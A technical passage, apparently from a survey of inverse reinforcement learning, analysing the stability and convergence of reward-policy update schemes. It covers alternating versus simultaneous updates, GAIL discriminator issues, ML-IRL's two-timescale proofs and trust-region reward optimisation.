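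A small calculation shows how this pull interacts with the order of updates. Let the policy pick A with probability $\sigma(q)$, where the logit $q$ is the log of the odds of A over B. In each round $q$ closes a fraction $b$ of its distance to $\theta$, and the reward takes a gradient step of size $a$:

$$q' = q + b(\theta - q), \qquad \theta' = \theta + a\,(0.8 - \sigma(q)).$$

In a simultaneous round the reward update uses the old $q$, as written. In an alternating round it uses $q'$.

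Near the solution, where $\theta = q = \ln 4$, the sigmoid has slope $c = 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. Write $x$ and $y$ for the distances of $\theta$ and $q$ from $\ln 4$. To a first approximation,

$$y' = bx + (1-b)y, \qquad x' = x - ac\,y \ \text{ (simultaneous)}, \qquad x' = x - ac\,y' \ \text{ (alternating)}.$$

Each version is a two-by-two matrix acting on $(x, y)$. Its eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - T\lambda + \Delta = 0$, where $T$ is the trace and $\Delta$ the determinant:

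| | $T$ | $\Delta$ | Stable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | $2 - b$ | $1 - b + abc$ | $ac < 1$ |
| Alternating | $2 - b - abc$ | $1 - b$ | $ac < (4-2b)/b$ |

The conditions in the last column hold for $b$ between 0 and 1. They follow from requiring both eigenvalues to have modulus below 1, which is equivalent to $|\Delta| < 1$ and $|T| < 1 + \Delta$. Updating the reward first in the alternating version gives the same eigenvalues.

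The $-b$ in the determinants comes from the policy's movement towards its soft-optimal value, and it shrinks the distance. Simultaneous updates add $abc$, which pushes outward like the $\eta^2$ in the bilinear game. Alternating updates remove this push, which leaves an inward spiral here but a cycle in the bilinear game, because that game has no $-b$.

If $a = 10$ and $b = 0.5$, then $ac = 1.6$, and the eigenvalues have modulus $\sqrt{1.3} \approx 1.14$ with simultaneous updates and $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ with alternating ones. Without the approximation, ten simultaneous rounds starting from $\theta = q = 0$ take the reward gap as high as 6.0 and as low as −1.9, and the policy's probability of A ranges from 30% to 99%. After ten alternating rounds from the same start, the gap is 1.34 and the policy picks A 81% of the time.

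Other settings separate the effects of order, relative speed and step size. The last two columns give the larger eigenvalue modulus, which is roughly the factor by which the distance from the solution changes each round.

| Reward step $a$ | Policy fraction $b$ | Simultaneous | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 | 0.60 |
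| 15 | 1 | 1.55 | 1.40 |

With a small reward step, the order of updates hardly matters. With a step of 10, the order determines whether the pair converges, and a faster policy helps the alternating version but makes the simultaneous one worse. With a step of 15, the pair diverges from the solution even if the policy reaches its optimum every round. Alternating updates with such a policy are the nested loop, which in this example converges only if the reward step $a$ is below $2/c = 12.5$.

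With alternating updates, the spiral disappears when

$$b \ge \frac{4ac}{(1+ac)^2}.$$

If $ac$ is below 1, the pair then approaches the solution without crossing back and forth over it indefinitely. For $a = 1$ this requires $b$ of at least 0.48, but for $a = 0.1$ 0.06 is enough, so a policy that updates slowly can keep up with a reward that updates slowly enough. If $ac$ is above 1, meeting the condition stops the spiral, but the reward then jumps across the solution every round. At $a = 10$ and $b = 1$, for example, these jumps shrink by 40% each round.

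This is only an illustration, with one state and exact gradients, and its stability conditions apply only near the solution. But its comparison of simultaneous and alternating updates agrees with a broader result. *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (Lee, Cho and Yun, 2024) covers smooth games in which each player's objective has curvature that pulls that player towards a best choice. In these games, both kinds of update converge with suitable steps, but alternating updates provably need fewer rounds. The bounds depend on three condition numbers, which measure how uneven the curvature is and how strongly the players interact. If all three equal 100, the bounds scale as about 10,200 for simultaneous and 2,200 for alternating updates, before constant factors. In IRL, entropy supplies curvature for the policy, but the reward player has none when the reward is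 linear, unless the learner adds something like a penalty on large weights.

### A gradient measured on the wrong policy

A lagging policy can even reverse the direction of a reward update. Suppose the reward gap is 2, which is too high. The soft-optimal policy would pick A 88% of the time, so the correct gradient is −0.08. If the policy has only reached a logit of 1, it picks A 73% of the time, and the measured gradient is +0.07. The reward therefore moves further from the solution and the policy later follows it, which starts the spirals described above.

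Convergence proofs have to limit this error. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the bias in the reward's gradient is at most a constant times the critic's tracking error. The critic estimates how good each action is, and the tracking error is the largest difference between its values under the current policy and under the optimal policy for the current reward. With further assumptions, the paper shows that the reward's gradient tends to zero on average. This doesn't guarantee finding the best reward, because a complicated reward model can have many points with zero gradient.

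Correcting reward updates with importance weights may be a more effective remedy than training the policy for longer. *rePIRL* (2026), which learns rewards for mathematical reasoning by language models, uses the same kind of reweighting as Finn and colleagues. It compares this with making more policy updates per round and attributes its gains to the reweighting.

In adversarial methods, the discriminator can also lag behind the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a single discriminator update per policy step leaves the discriminator under-trained. Its reward is then noisy, and the policy can exploit its errors. The paper makes several discriminator updates per policy step, trains on stored samples from earlier rounds as well as new ones, and clips extreme rewards.

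The advice to update the reward slowly still applies to maximum-entropy IRL, where each correction to the reward is accurate only if the policy has adapted to the current reward. GAIL's reward is a local correction to the latest policy, so the discriminator has to keep up with the policy instead.

### An equilibrium in the wrong place

Even without lag, GAIL can drift away from the state it aims for, in which the policy equals the expert's and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) modelled training as a system of differential equations and used control theory to analyse it. They found that, with an entropy bonus, this state is not an equilibrium, so the policy moves away even if training starts there.

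In the two-action example, when the policy matches the expert by picking A 80% of the time, GAIL's reward is the same for both actions. Only entropy then affects the policy, and it pushes it toward 50%. If the discriminator is always optimal for the current policy, the equilibrium is about 76% with an entropy weight of 0.1 and about 61% with a weight of 1. Maximum-entropy IRL avoids this bias because its rewards for the two actions still differ by $\ln 4$, which exactly balances the effect of entropy at the expert's policy.

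Setting the entropy weight to zero would restore the equilibrium, but Luo and colleagues keep the term because it encourages exploration and limits overfitting. They add a controller, a correction that pushes both the policy and the discriminator towards the desired state. Their proof that the corrected system converges covers only a simplified one-step problem, and it requires suitable settings and a starting point close enough to the desired state. The policy's half of the controller requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner is trying to find. The practical version, C-GAIL, therefore controls only the discriminator, with a penalty on $(D - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$.

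In tests on five simulated control tasks with four demonstrations each, C-GAIL trained more smoothly than a widely used variant of GAIL. Its return oscillated over a range less than a third as wide on the two-legged Walker and about a tenth as wide on the four-legged Ant. On the one-legged Hopper, C-GAIL converged five times as fast.

The theorem does not fully explain these gains. A policy that settles at 76% is biased but does not necessarily oscillate, and the practical version leaves the policy's entropy term unchanged, so the policy still drifts away from the expert. The penalty more likely helps by damping the discriminator's swings. The analysis also treats training as continuous in time, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot be used to compare simultaneous and alternating updates or to determine how large a step is safe.

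### Too much contrast, or too little

Damping the discriminator also helps when it separates the expert's runs from the learner's too well. Suppose the learner's car is still driving in the wrong part of the city. A good discriminator outputs nearly zero on every street the car uses, so GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is also nearly zero on all of them. The policy receives almost the same reward for two wrong streets, even if one is much closer to the expert's route.

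How severe this is depends on the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) separate the discriminator, which estimates $\ell$, the log of the ratio of the expert's occupancy to the learner's, from the reward assignment function, which converts $\ell$ into a reward. For GAIL this function is $\log(1 + e^{\ell})$, and for AIRL it is $\ell$ itself. On two streets with $\ell = -5$ and $\ell = -10$, GAIL's rewards differ by less than 0.01 and AIRL's by 5, so a discriminator that is informative under AIRL's formula can be nearly useless under GAIL's.

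Chirra and colleagues then automated the search for better formulas. A language model combined and modified existing formulas, and the search kept those that produced policies closest to the expert's behaviour. The resulting method outperformed GAIL and AIRL on control tasks and simple video games that were not used in the search. They attribute the improvement to more informative rewards. In exchange, they gave up any theoretical guarantee of convergence.

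GAIL's formula causes a different problem at the other extreme, when the discriminator's output approaches one. The reward is 0.69 when the output is one half, but 9.2 when it is 0.9999. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that discriminators often become overconfident early in training. If one gives a poor action a score near one, the reward spikes and the policy shifts sharply towards that action. The survey describes CREDO, a method that clips these outliers.

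Training can also fail while appearing stable. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) applied GAIL to Klask, a tabletop game in which each player moves a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. To reduce the risk of an overpowering discriminator, the study froze it whenever its accuracy on the learner's samples exceeded 75%. Training was numerically stable, with a discriminator loss of about 0.68 and an accuracy of 55–60%, but the agent played poorly and mostly drifted passively towards the centre.

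To find out what the discriminator had learned, Sohm and colleagues took recorded expert situations and varied only the distance between peg and ball. The discriminator's score fell steadily as the distance grew, so it had correctly learned that experts stay near the ball. But the score ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52. Under GAIL's standard formula, the reward therefore differs by about 0.05 between the best and worst positions.

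It is uncertain whether the flat reward caused the poor play. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the learner could command up to 1.0 and did so almost all the time. Sohm and colleagues point out that the discriminator may have separated the two by speed alone, although an accuracy of 55–60% seems low for such an easy distinction. The loss curve could not have revealed the failure, because a discriminator that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69, and so does the best possible discriminator once the learner matches the expert perfectly.

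### Why alternation gets both blame and credit

Published accounts of alternating updates conflict, sometimes within one paper. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, attribute the instability of adversarial IRL to its alternation between reward and policy optimisation. They then describe a more stable single-loop method by Zeng and colleagues that also alternates, between one round of policy improvement and one reward step.

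Both methods alternate between updating the policy and updating the reward, so the order of updates cannot explain the difference. In the adversarial algorithm Chen and colleagues describe, the learner trains the policy fully and then chooses the reward that maximises the expert's advantage over that policy. In the single-loop version, the learner updates the reward by one gradient step, which is smaller when the planned training is longer.

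Even with the entropy bonus and a policy trained fully every round, the two-action example cycles if each reward update sets $\theta$ to whichever value between −3 and 3 most favours the expert over the current policy. At $\theta = 3$ the policy picks A 95% of the time, more often than the expert, so $\theta$ jumps to −3. The policy then picks A only 5% of the time, and $\theta$ jumps back to 3. The cycle never ends, and its average is also wrong, because the policy picks A half the time overall. The earlier run used the same order and a fully trained policy but updated $\theta$ with gradient steps of size 4, and it converged.

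GAIL's discriminator usually takes small steps too, so GAIL needs a separate explanation. Its problem is more that the reward changes with every policy and can become too flat or too steep to guide the policy. "Alternating" has two meanings in this literature. In game theory, it means that the second player's update uses the first player's latest move, which generally helps. In IRL, it often means that neither player finishes optimising before the other moves, which saves computation but lets the policy lag behind the reward. A single-loop method works despite that lag only if the reward changes slowly enough for the policy to keep up.

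## One policy step, then one small reward step: the two-timescale method

ML-IRL, an algorithm by Zeng and colleagues, uses a single loop that takes one policy step and one reward step per round. They prove that it converges if the reward step is small enough for the number of rounds, and the proof shows why tasks with a long time horizon need a much smaller step.

### One round of the algorithm

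Round $k$ begins with reward parameters $\theta_k$ and a policy $\pi_k$.

1. Evaluate the policy. Compute $Q_k(s,a)$, the reward plus entropy that the learner would collect by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi_k$ afterwards.
2. Improve the policy by making $\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s)$ proportional to $e^{Q_k(s,a)}$.
3. Draw one expert trajectory from the demonstrations, and run $\pi_{k+1}$ to produce one learner trajectory.
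4. Along each trajectory, add up the discounted reward gradients $\gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)$. The expert's sum minus the learner's is the gradient estimate $g_k$.
5. Set $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha g_k$, where $\alpha$ is the reward step.

Steps 1 and 2 are one round of soft policy iteration. The formula in step 2 has the same form as the one for the soft-optimal policy, but $Q_k$ is calculated as if the learner keeps following its old policy after the next action. Repeating the two steps with the same reward removes this difference. On a road network without loops, the first round makes the last decision before the station soft-optimal, because no later choice affects it. The second round does the same for the decision before that, and so on. The two-action example has only one decision, so one round is enough.

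The gradient estimate in step 4 is very noisy. Suppose the reward gap in the two-action example is 1, so the policy picks A 73% of the time and the exact gradient is 0.07. The estimate from one pair of trajectories is +1 if only the expert picked A (22% of rounds), −1 if only the learner did (15%), and 0 otherwise. A small $\alpha$ lets these errors average out over many rounds. The noise persists at the solution, where the exact gradient is zero but $g_k$ is still +1 or −1 in about a third of rounds.

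The reward update uses the new policy $\pi_{k+1}$, so the updates alternate in the game-theoretic sense. This order was more stable in the earlier calculations.

### Why the policy is the fast variable

The method comes from two-timescale stochastic approximation, a way of solving two coupled problems with noisy updates. *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (Borkar, 1997) analysed its long-run behaviour with differential equations. If one variable moves much more slowly than the other, it is nearly constant over a short stretch of training, so the fast variable has time to settle. Over a long stretch, the slow variable moves almost as if the fast one had always been settled. In IRL, the reward is the slow variable, so it changes roughly as it would in the nested loop, without a full policy search in every round.

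Hong, Wai and colleagues (2020) derived convergence rates for this idea in *A Two-Timescale Stochastic Algorithm Framework for Bilevel Optimization*. They study an outer variable $x$ and an inner variable $y$ whose best value $y^*(x)$ depends on $x$. Each round updates $y$ with a noisy gradient step of size $\beta$, then uses the new $y$ to update $x$ with a noisy gradient step of size $\alpha$. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ must tend to zero. When the outer problem may be nonconvex, they set $\alpha$ proportional to $K^{-3/5}$ and $\beta$ proportional to $K^{-2/5}$, where $K$ is the number of rounds. For 100,000 rounds, the outer step size is 0.001 and the inner step size is 0.01, before constant factors.

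In IRL the reward is the outer variable and the policy is the inner one. The policy can be updated quickly because, for a fixed reward, it has a single target and soft policy iteration converges to it linearly, removing at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error each round. The reward has no comparable target when the policy is fixed. With linear rewards, the objective is linear in $\theta$ for a fixed policy, so the best reward lies at whatever limit the learner has set. This made the reward jump between −3 and 3 in the earlier cycle. Updating the reward faster would bring the learner closer to that cycle.

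Zeng and colleagues could not apply the 2020 theorem directly because it requires a strongly convex inner problem, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The reinforcement learning objective generally does not have this shape as a function of the policy's action probabilities. Their proof uses the linear convergence of soft policy iteration in place of strong convexity.

IRL also avoids a computationally demanding step. In a general two-level problem, the outer gradient includes a term for how $y^*(x)$ changes with $x$, and computing it involves inverting a matrix of second derivatives. The likelihood gradient has no such term because the soft-optimal policy already maximises reward plus entropy, so a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on $V_\theta(s_0)$. The learner only needs to sample the policy's behaviour.

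### How far the policy lags

Let the lag $e_k$ be the largest difference, over all state-action pairs, between $Q_k$ and the soft-optimal Q-values for $\theta_k$. The log-probabilities of $\pi_{k+1}$ then differ from those of the soft-optimal policy by at most $2e_k$.

First suppose that the reward stays fixed. Let $\mathcal{T}(Q)$ be the result of applying one step of soft value iteration to a set of Q-values $Q$. The soft-optimal values are the ones that $\mathcal{T}$ leaves unchanged. If every entry of $Q$ is within $e$ of its soft-optimal value, so is the smoothed maximum $V$, and discounting reduces the error in $\mathcal{T}(Q)$ to at most $\gamma e$. The new policy's true Q-values lie between $\mathcal{T}(Q_k)$ and the soft-optimal values, so one round of soft policy iteration shrinks the lag to at most $\gamma$ times its old size.

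Now let the reward move. If $L_r$ is the largest possible size of the reward's gradient, moving $\theta$ by a distance $d$ changes any single reward by at most $L_r d$. Over a whole discounted run, these changes can add up to $L_r d/(1-\gamma)$. The Q-values of the current policy and those of the soft-optimal policy can both shift by this much, in opposite directions, so

$$e_k \le \gamma\, e_{k-1} + \frac{2L_r}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert \theta_k - \theta_{k-1} \rVert.$$

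If changes to the reward add at most $\delta$ to the lag in each round, the lag settles at or below $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, the level at which each round removes as much lag as those changes add. The table shows the effect of the discount factor when no single reward changes by more than 0.001 per round.

| | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the lag that each round is sure to remove | 10% | 1% |
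| Rounds needed to halve the lag | 7 | 69 |
| Most that the reward can add per round | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Level at or below which the lag settles | 0.2 | 20 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the policy's probabilities are guaranteed to be within a factor of $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, of the soft-optimal ones. With 0.99, the factor is $e^{40}$, which is too large to be useful. To bring it back to 1.5, the reward would have to change 100 times more slowly.

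The reward step itself has to shrink even more. The gradient estimate adds up gradients over the whole run, so its size can reach $2L_r/(1-\gamma)$. Substituting this into the bound gives a long-run lag of at most

$$\frac{4\alpha L_r^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

Going from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this by 1,000.

These worst-case figures assume that every reward update pushes in the most harmful direction and that the policy never improves faster than the guarantee. On a road network with three decisions and no loops, soft policy iteration is exact after three rounds even if $\gamma$ is 0.99. The linear model in the previous section, where the policy closes a fraction $b$ of its distance to the target, also gives a milder result. If $b$ is $1-\gamma$, the largest reward step that avoids a spiral falls by a factor of ten, from 0.16 to 0.016. Measuring the lag on the task at hand is a better way to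 set the reward step than using the bound.

### From a lagging policy to a biased gradient

The reward gradient is biased to the extent that $\pi_{k+1}$ and the soft-optimal policy visit different state-action pairs. Zeng and colleagues show that this bias is at most a constant times the lag. When the bias is smaller than the exact gradient, the update is still an ascent direction on average. Near the solution, the exact gradient is small, so even a slight lag can reverse the update's direction. The remaining lag therefore limits how close the learner can reliably get to the solution, and only a smaller reward step can bring it closer.

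To complete the proof, Zeng and colleagues add up the change in log-likelihood over all $K$ rounds. The average squared gradient is at most the sum of three parts, each with its own constant $c_i$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \ell(\theta_k) \rVert^2 \;\le\; c_1 \alpha \;+\; c_2 \cdot (\text{average lag}) \;+\; \frac{c_3}{K\alpha}.$$

The first part comes from noisy steps that overshoot, and the second from the bias. The third depends on how far the initial reward is from the solution, because a learner that takes tiny steps may still be far from it when the run ends.

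### Choosing the reward step

Zeng and colleagues set $\alpha = \alpha_0/K^s$, with $s$ between 0 and 1. The step is constant within a run, but it is smaller for longer runs, so the learner has to choose $K$ in advance. Their main theorem then gives one rate for the policy's error and another for the reward's gradient, where $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \log \pi_{k+1} - \log \pi_{\theta_k} \rVert_\infty = O(K^{-1}) + O(K^{-s}),$$

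$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \ell(\theta_k) \rVert^2 = O(K^{-s}) + O(K^{-(1-s)}) + O(K^{-1}).$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ takes the largest difference over all states and actions. The $K^{-1}$ terms come from the initial lag, which fades during training. For a run of 10,000 rounds with all constants set to 1, the other terms are as follows.

| $s$ | Reward step | Lag and noise, $K^{-s}$ | Distance left to travel, $K^{-(1-s)}$ |
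|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

A larger $s$ keeps the policy closer to optimal but leaves the reward less well optimized. The larger of the two terms determines the gradient's rate, so the best choice is $s = 1/2$, which makes both terms equal to $K^{-1/2}$. This is somewhat faster than the $K^{-2/5}$ that Hong and colleagues obtained for a comparable outer problem, probably because their inner steps are noisy and must also shrink. ML-IRL's policy step uses exact Q-values and can stay at full size.

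The bound is on the *squared* gradient, so the gradient itself shrinks only as $K^{-1/4}$. With linear rewards, the gradient is the difference between the expert's feature totals and the policy's, so for a true reward with given weights, its size also limits the imitation gap. Halving that limit takes 16 times as many rounds.

### What the proof assumes and what it guarantees

The first of the theorem's three main assumptions is ergodicity. Under any policy, the learner must be able to get from every state to every other, and the effect of its starting state must shrink at a geometric rate. The proof uses this to bound how much a small change in the policy alters the states the learner visits. A drive that ends at the station meets the condition only if the car goes back to the house and starts again.

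The second assumption is that the reward changes smoothly with its parameters, with a bounded gradient. Linear rewards with bounded features satisfy this, but the networks in Zeng and colleagues' experiments strictly speaking do not, because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and whose gradient jumps at zero.

The third assumption is that the learner knows the exact soft Q-value of every state-action pair in every round, which in practice requires a full model of the environment. Renard and colleagues object that the algorithm also needs infinitely long trajectories to estimate the gradient, so nobody can implement it as written from samples alone.

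Another restriction is that the bound on the gradient's bias grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs. For a grid of 16,384 squares with four moves each, that factor is 256. For a robot with continuous joint angles, it is infinite, so the proof as written does not cover the simulated robots in the paper's experiments.

Those experiments use a practical version of the algorithm. In each round, the learner runs 10 episodes and trains its policy and Q-networks on them with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning method. It then draws five expert and five learner trajectories and updates the reward once. The practical version also makes the policy change faster than the reward, by training it more often and with a larger step size (0.003, compared with 0.0001 for the reward). However, this schedule allows few reward updates. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running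 robot whose episodes last 1,000 steps, the budget of two million environment interactions covers at most 200.

When the assumptions hold, the learner approaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the likelihood is zero. With a neural-network reward, this may be only a local optimum. The guarantee is for the average over rounds, so it applies to a round picked at random but not necessarily to the last one. Individual updates can make the reward worse, which trust-region methods try to prevent.

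The reward may never converge even if the gradient approaches zero. In the earlier case of three demonstrations that all pick A, the gradient approaches zero, so the theorem holds, but $\theta$ grows without limit.

For linear rewards, this is a global optimum when the log-likelihood is concave. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that it is concave for the expert's true distribution of behaviour, and for recorded demonstrations if transitions are deterministic. If transitions are random, the $V$ terms in the log-likelihood of a finite set of demonstrations do not cancel exactly, and the remainder generally makes the log-likelihood non-concave.

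ML-IRL avoids this difficulty because the gradient it computes in step 4 leaves out the remaining $V$ terms. On average, and apart from lag, this gradient matches that of the min-max game between reward and policy described earlier. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this game is convex in the reward even for finite data and random transitions. With linear rewards, the algorithm therefore still moves toward a global optimum of the min-max game, though that optimum may differ slightly from the reward that makes the recorded actions most likely.

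### Rewards represented by neural networks

*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee of a global optimum to certain neural networks and drops the requirement for exact Q-values. The reward and the Q-function are both networks with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units. The learner estimates Q-values by soft Q-learning. At each step, it compares the current estimate for one state-action pair with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, then adjusts the Q-network's weights to reduce the difference.

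They analyse two schedules. The first takes $k+2$ soft Q-learning steps in round $k$, so the policy search gets longer as training goes on. The second is a true single loop, with one Q-learning step per round. Apart from an error due to the network's limited width, the average squared gradient falls as $K^{-1/4}$ under the first schedule and $K^{-1/8}$ under the second. The table below gives the work needed to reduce this average to 0.1, with constants set to 1 and the width error ignored.

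| Schedule | Reward updates | Q-learning steps |
|---|---|---|
| ML-IRL with exact Q-values | 100 | none, because the values are given |
| Growing policy search | 10,000 | 50 million |
| One Q-learning step per round | 100 million | 100 million |

These bounds, which may be loose, give no reason to expect the single loop to take less computation than the growing search. To reach the same accuracy, the two schedules need about the same number of Q-learning steps, and the single loop needs 10,000 times as many reward updates, each with a new learner trajectory. Zhang and colleagues present the single loop as a way to reduce computation because the growing search takes on the order of $K^2$ steps over $K$ rounds, but the single loop needs far more rounds to reach the same accuracy.

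The guarantee of a global optimum depends on the network's width. When a very wide network starts from random weights, training barely moves each weight, and the output is almost a linear function of the weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, the objective is then concave in the reward's parameters up to an error of order $m^{-1/2}$. As the width grows to infinity, every stationary point becomes a global optimum, because the network in effect becomes a linear reward with a very large number of random features.

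With a network of finite width $m$, some error remains however long training lasts. The slowest-shrinking part of this error scales as $m^{-1/4}$, so reducing it tenfold requires a network 10,000 times as wide. The proof also assumes a finite set of actions and, among other conditions, a mean-square version of the contraction that made soft policy iteration converge. The experiments again used soft actor-critic, with 10 episodes per reward update and hidden layers of only 64 units, so they tested a related method rather than the single-step algorithm in the theorem.

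The 2022 proof guarantees convergence to a stationary point for any smooth reward, and only its global guarantee requires a linear reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe it too narrowly when they write that it guarantees convergence only for linear rewards. They prove that their own algorithm maximises the likelihood, but many rewards can do that equally well, so the proof does not establish their claim that the algorithm can recover the true reward.

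### Learning from sampled runs

Renard and colleagues kept linear rewards but replaced the exact Q-values with estimates from a simulator. Their algorithm is primal-dual, meaning it updates the policy and the weights on feature mismatches together. It assumes a generative model, a simulator that the learner can start in any state with any action.

The estimates avoid infinitely long runs by having the simulator end the run with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. A run therefore reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, and its undiscounted sum of rewards has the same expected value as the discounted sum over an endless run. With a discount factor of 0.99, a run lasts about 100 steps on average.

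In each round, the learner estimates the Q-value of every state-action pair from several runs, takes one soft policy iteration step, and then updates the reward weights. The size of the reward step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, which is the same scaling as $s = 1/2$. Training starts with a reward of zero and a uniformly random policy, which is soft-optimal for that reward, so the policy does not lag behind the reward at the beginning. The algorithm returns the average of the rewards from all rounds.

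Renard and colleagues state two results in terms of $\varepsilon$, the error the user will accept:

- With an expected number of samples of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, the learner finds a reward under which the expert is $\varepsilon$-optimal. This means that no policy would collect more than $\varepsilon$ more reward plus entropy than the expert does.
- With order $1/\varepsilon^4$, the soft-optimal policy for the learned reward gives every action in every state nearly the same probability as the expert does. More precisely, the total variation distance is at most $\varepsilon$ in each state. For two actions, this is the difference in the probability of picking A.

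The second result needs more samples because a reward can make the expert look almost optimal while producing a noticeably different policy. In the two-action example, suppose the learned gap is 1 instead of $\ln 4$. The expert then falls short of the best possible reward plus entropy by only 0.013, but the learned policy picks A 73% of the time instead of 80%, a distance of 0.07. The shortfall grows roughly with the square of the distance between the policies. To reduce that distance to $\varepsilon$, the learner must reduce the shortfall to about $\varepsilon^2$, and substituting $\varepsilon^2$ for $\varepsilon$ in the first count gives $1/\varepsilon^4$. For an error of 0.01, that is 100 million samples instead of 10,000, before constant factors.

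Entropy makes the second result possible because it ensures that when the shortfall is small, the two policies are close in the states the expert visits often. Without entropy, a reward can make the expert nearly optimal and still produce a policy that always picks A, as the average reward in the five-round cycle did.

The constants can be large. Renard and colleagues count $2BT/(1-\gamma)$ samples in total, where $B$ is the number of runs per estimate. But every state-action pair needs its own $B$ runs in each round, so that total should be multiplied by roughly the number of pairs. This does not change the dependence on $\varepsilon$, but on the grid with 65,536 pairs, a single round at $\gamma = 0.99$ would take about 6.5 million steps even with one run per pair. Renard and colleagues acknowledge that re-estimating every value may be infeasible in large environments.

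Both results require the learner's policies to reach the relevant states, which Renard and colleagues ensure by starting some runs in every state. The second also requires the expert to visit every state with positive probability. The driver who never enters the side streets does not meet this condition, so the second result does not guarantee anything about how the learned policy would behave there.

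Some reward in the allowed class must also explain the expert well. Renard and colleagues cap the sum of the absolute weights at 1. If A and B have one weight each, the reward gap cannot exceed 1, so with an entropy weight of 1 the shortfall of 0.013 would remain however long training lasted. A larger cap or a smaller entropy weight would remove the shortfall. The bound depends on the length of the demonstrations but not on their number. It cannot be taken literally for three demonstrations, because more simulated runs do not correct a misleading sample of expert behaviour.

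### Convergence results from 2025 and 2026

Later work relaxes some of these conditions, often by adding others. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the average gradient tends to zero, and describes this as the strongest guarantee available without assuming a convex reward model. It assumes the limit on the gradient's bias that Zeng and colleagues derive from ergodicity.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) increases the number of inner steps very slowly, from one in the first round to five in the 10,000th. The average squared gradient falls as $K^{-1/2}$, the same rate as ML-IRL's. With linear rewards, the difference in total reward between the expert and the learned policy falls as $K^{-1/4}$, as expected from taking the square root. A schedule between the single and the nested loop can thus match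 the single loop's rate with only a few extra policy steps.

*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) covers two-level reinforcement-learning problems in general and uses the exponential form of the soft-optimal policy to avoid second derivatives. The method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ outer iterations and, up to logarithmic factors, $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The previous best result assumed the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which a small gradient implies that the outer objective is close to its best value. The new proof does not need this condition, which neural-network rewards may well violate.

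Most of these proofs assume that each estimate uses separate trajectories, but a robot often learns from one continuous run in which successive samples are correlated. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers this case. It proves that the fast variable can never grow much beyond the largest value the slow variable has reached so far, and uses this to show that both stay bounded and converge. The result assumes that the slow variable has a single equilibrium that attracts it from every starting point, which is not true for a neural-network reward with several local optima. Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, analyses Borkar's original algorithm with martingales, a standard tool for showing that random errors average out.

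*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) argues that any loop between reward and policy, even a single one, inevitably adds computation and instability. It is right about computation, since every reward update in ML-IRL needs new runs of the latest policy. Changing the reward slowly enough can avoid instability, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the step size proven to be safe may be too small to be practical.

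## Limiting how far each round may move

A learner can limit how much each round may change and take the largest reward step that limit allows, rather than relying on a very small one. Such a limit is called a trust region. TRPO, the reinforcement-learning method inside GAIL, applies one to the policy while the reward stays fixed. Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO) limits changes to the reward instead. Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning (TRIRL) limits changes to the policy, then shrinks the reward step to match. TRRO and TRIRL are both designed for monotonic improvement, meaning that no round makes the learner's fit worse.

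### A penalty on changes to the reward

TRRO, by Chen and colleagues, starts each round with a reward $r_{\text{old}}$ and its soft-optimal policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. To compute the exact likelihood of a new reward, the learner would have to train a new policy on it. TRRO avoids this by pretending that the policy will stay the same:

$$\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - H(\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

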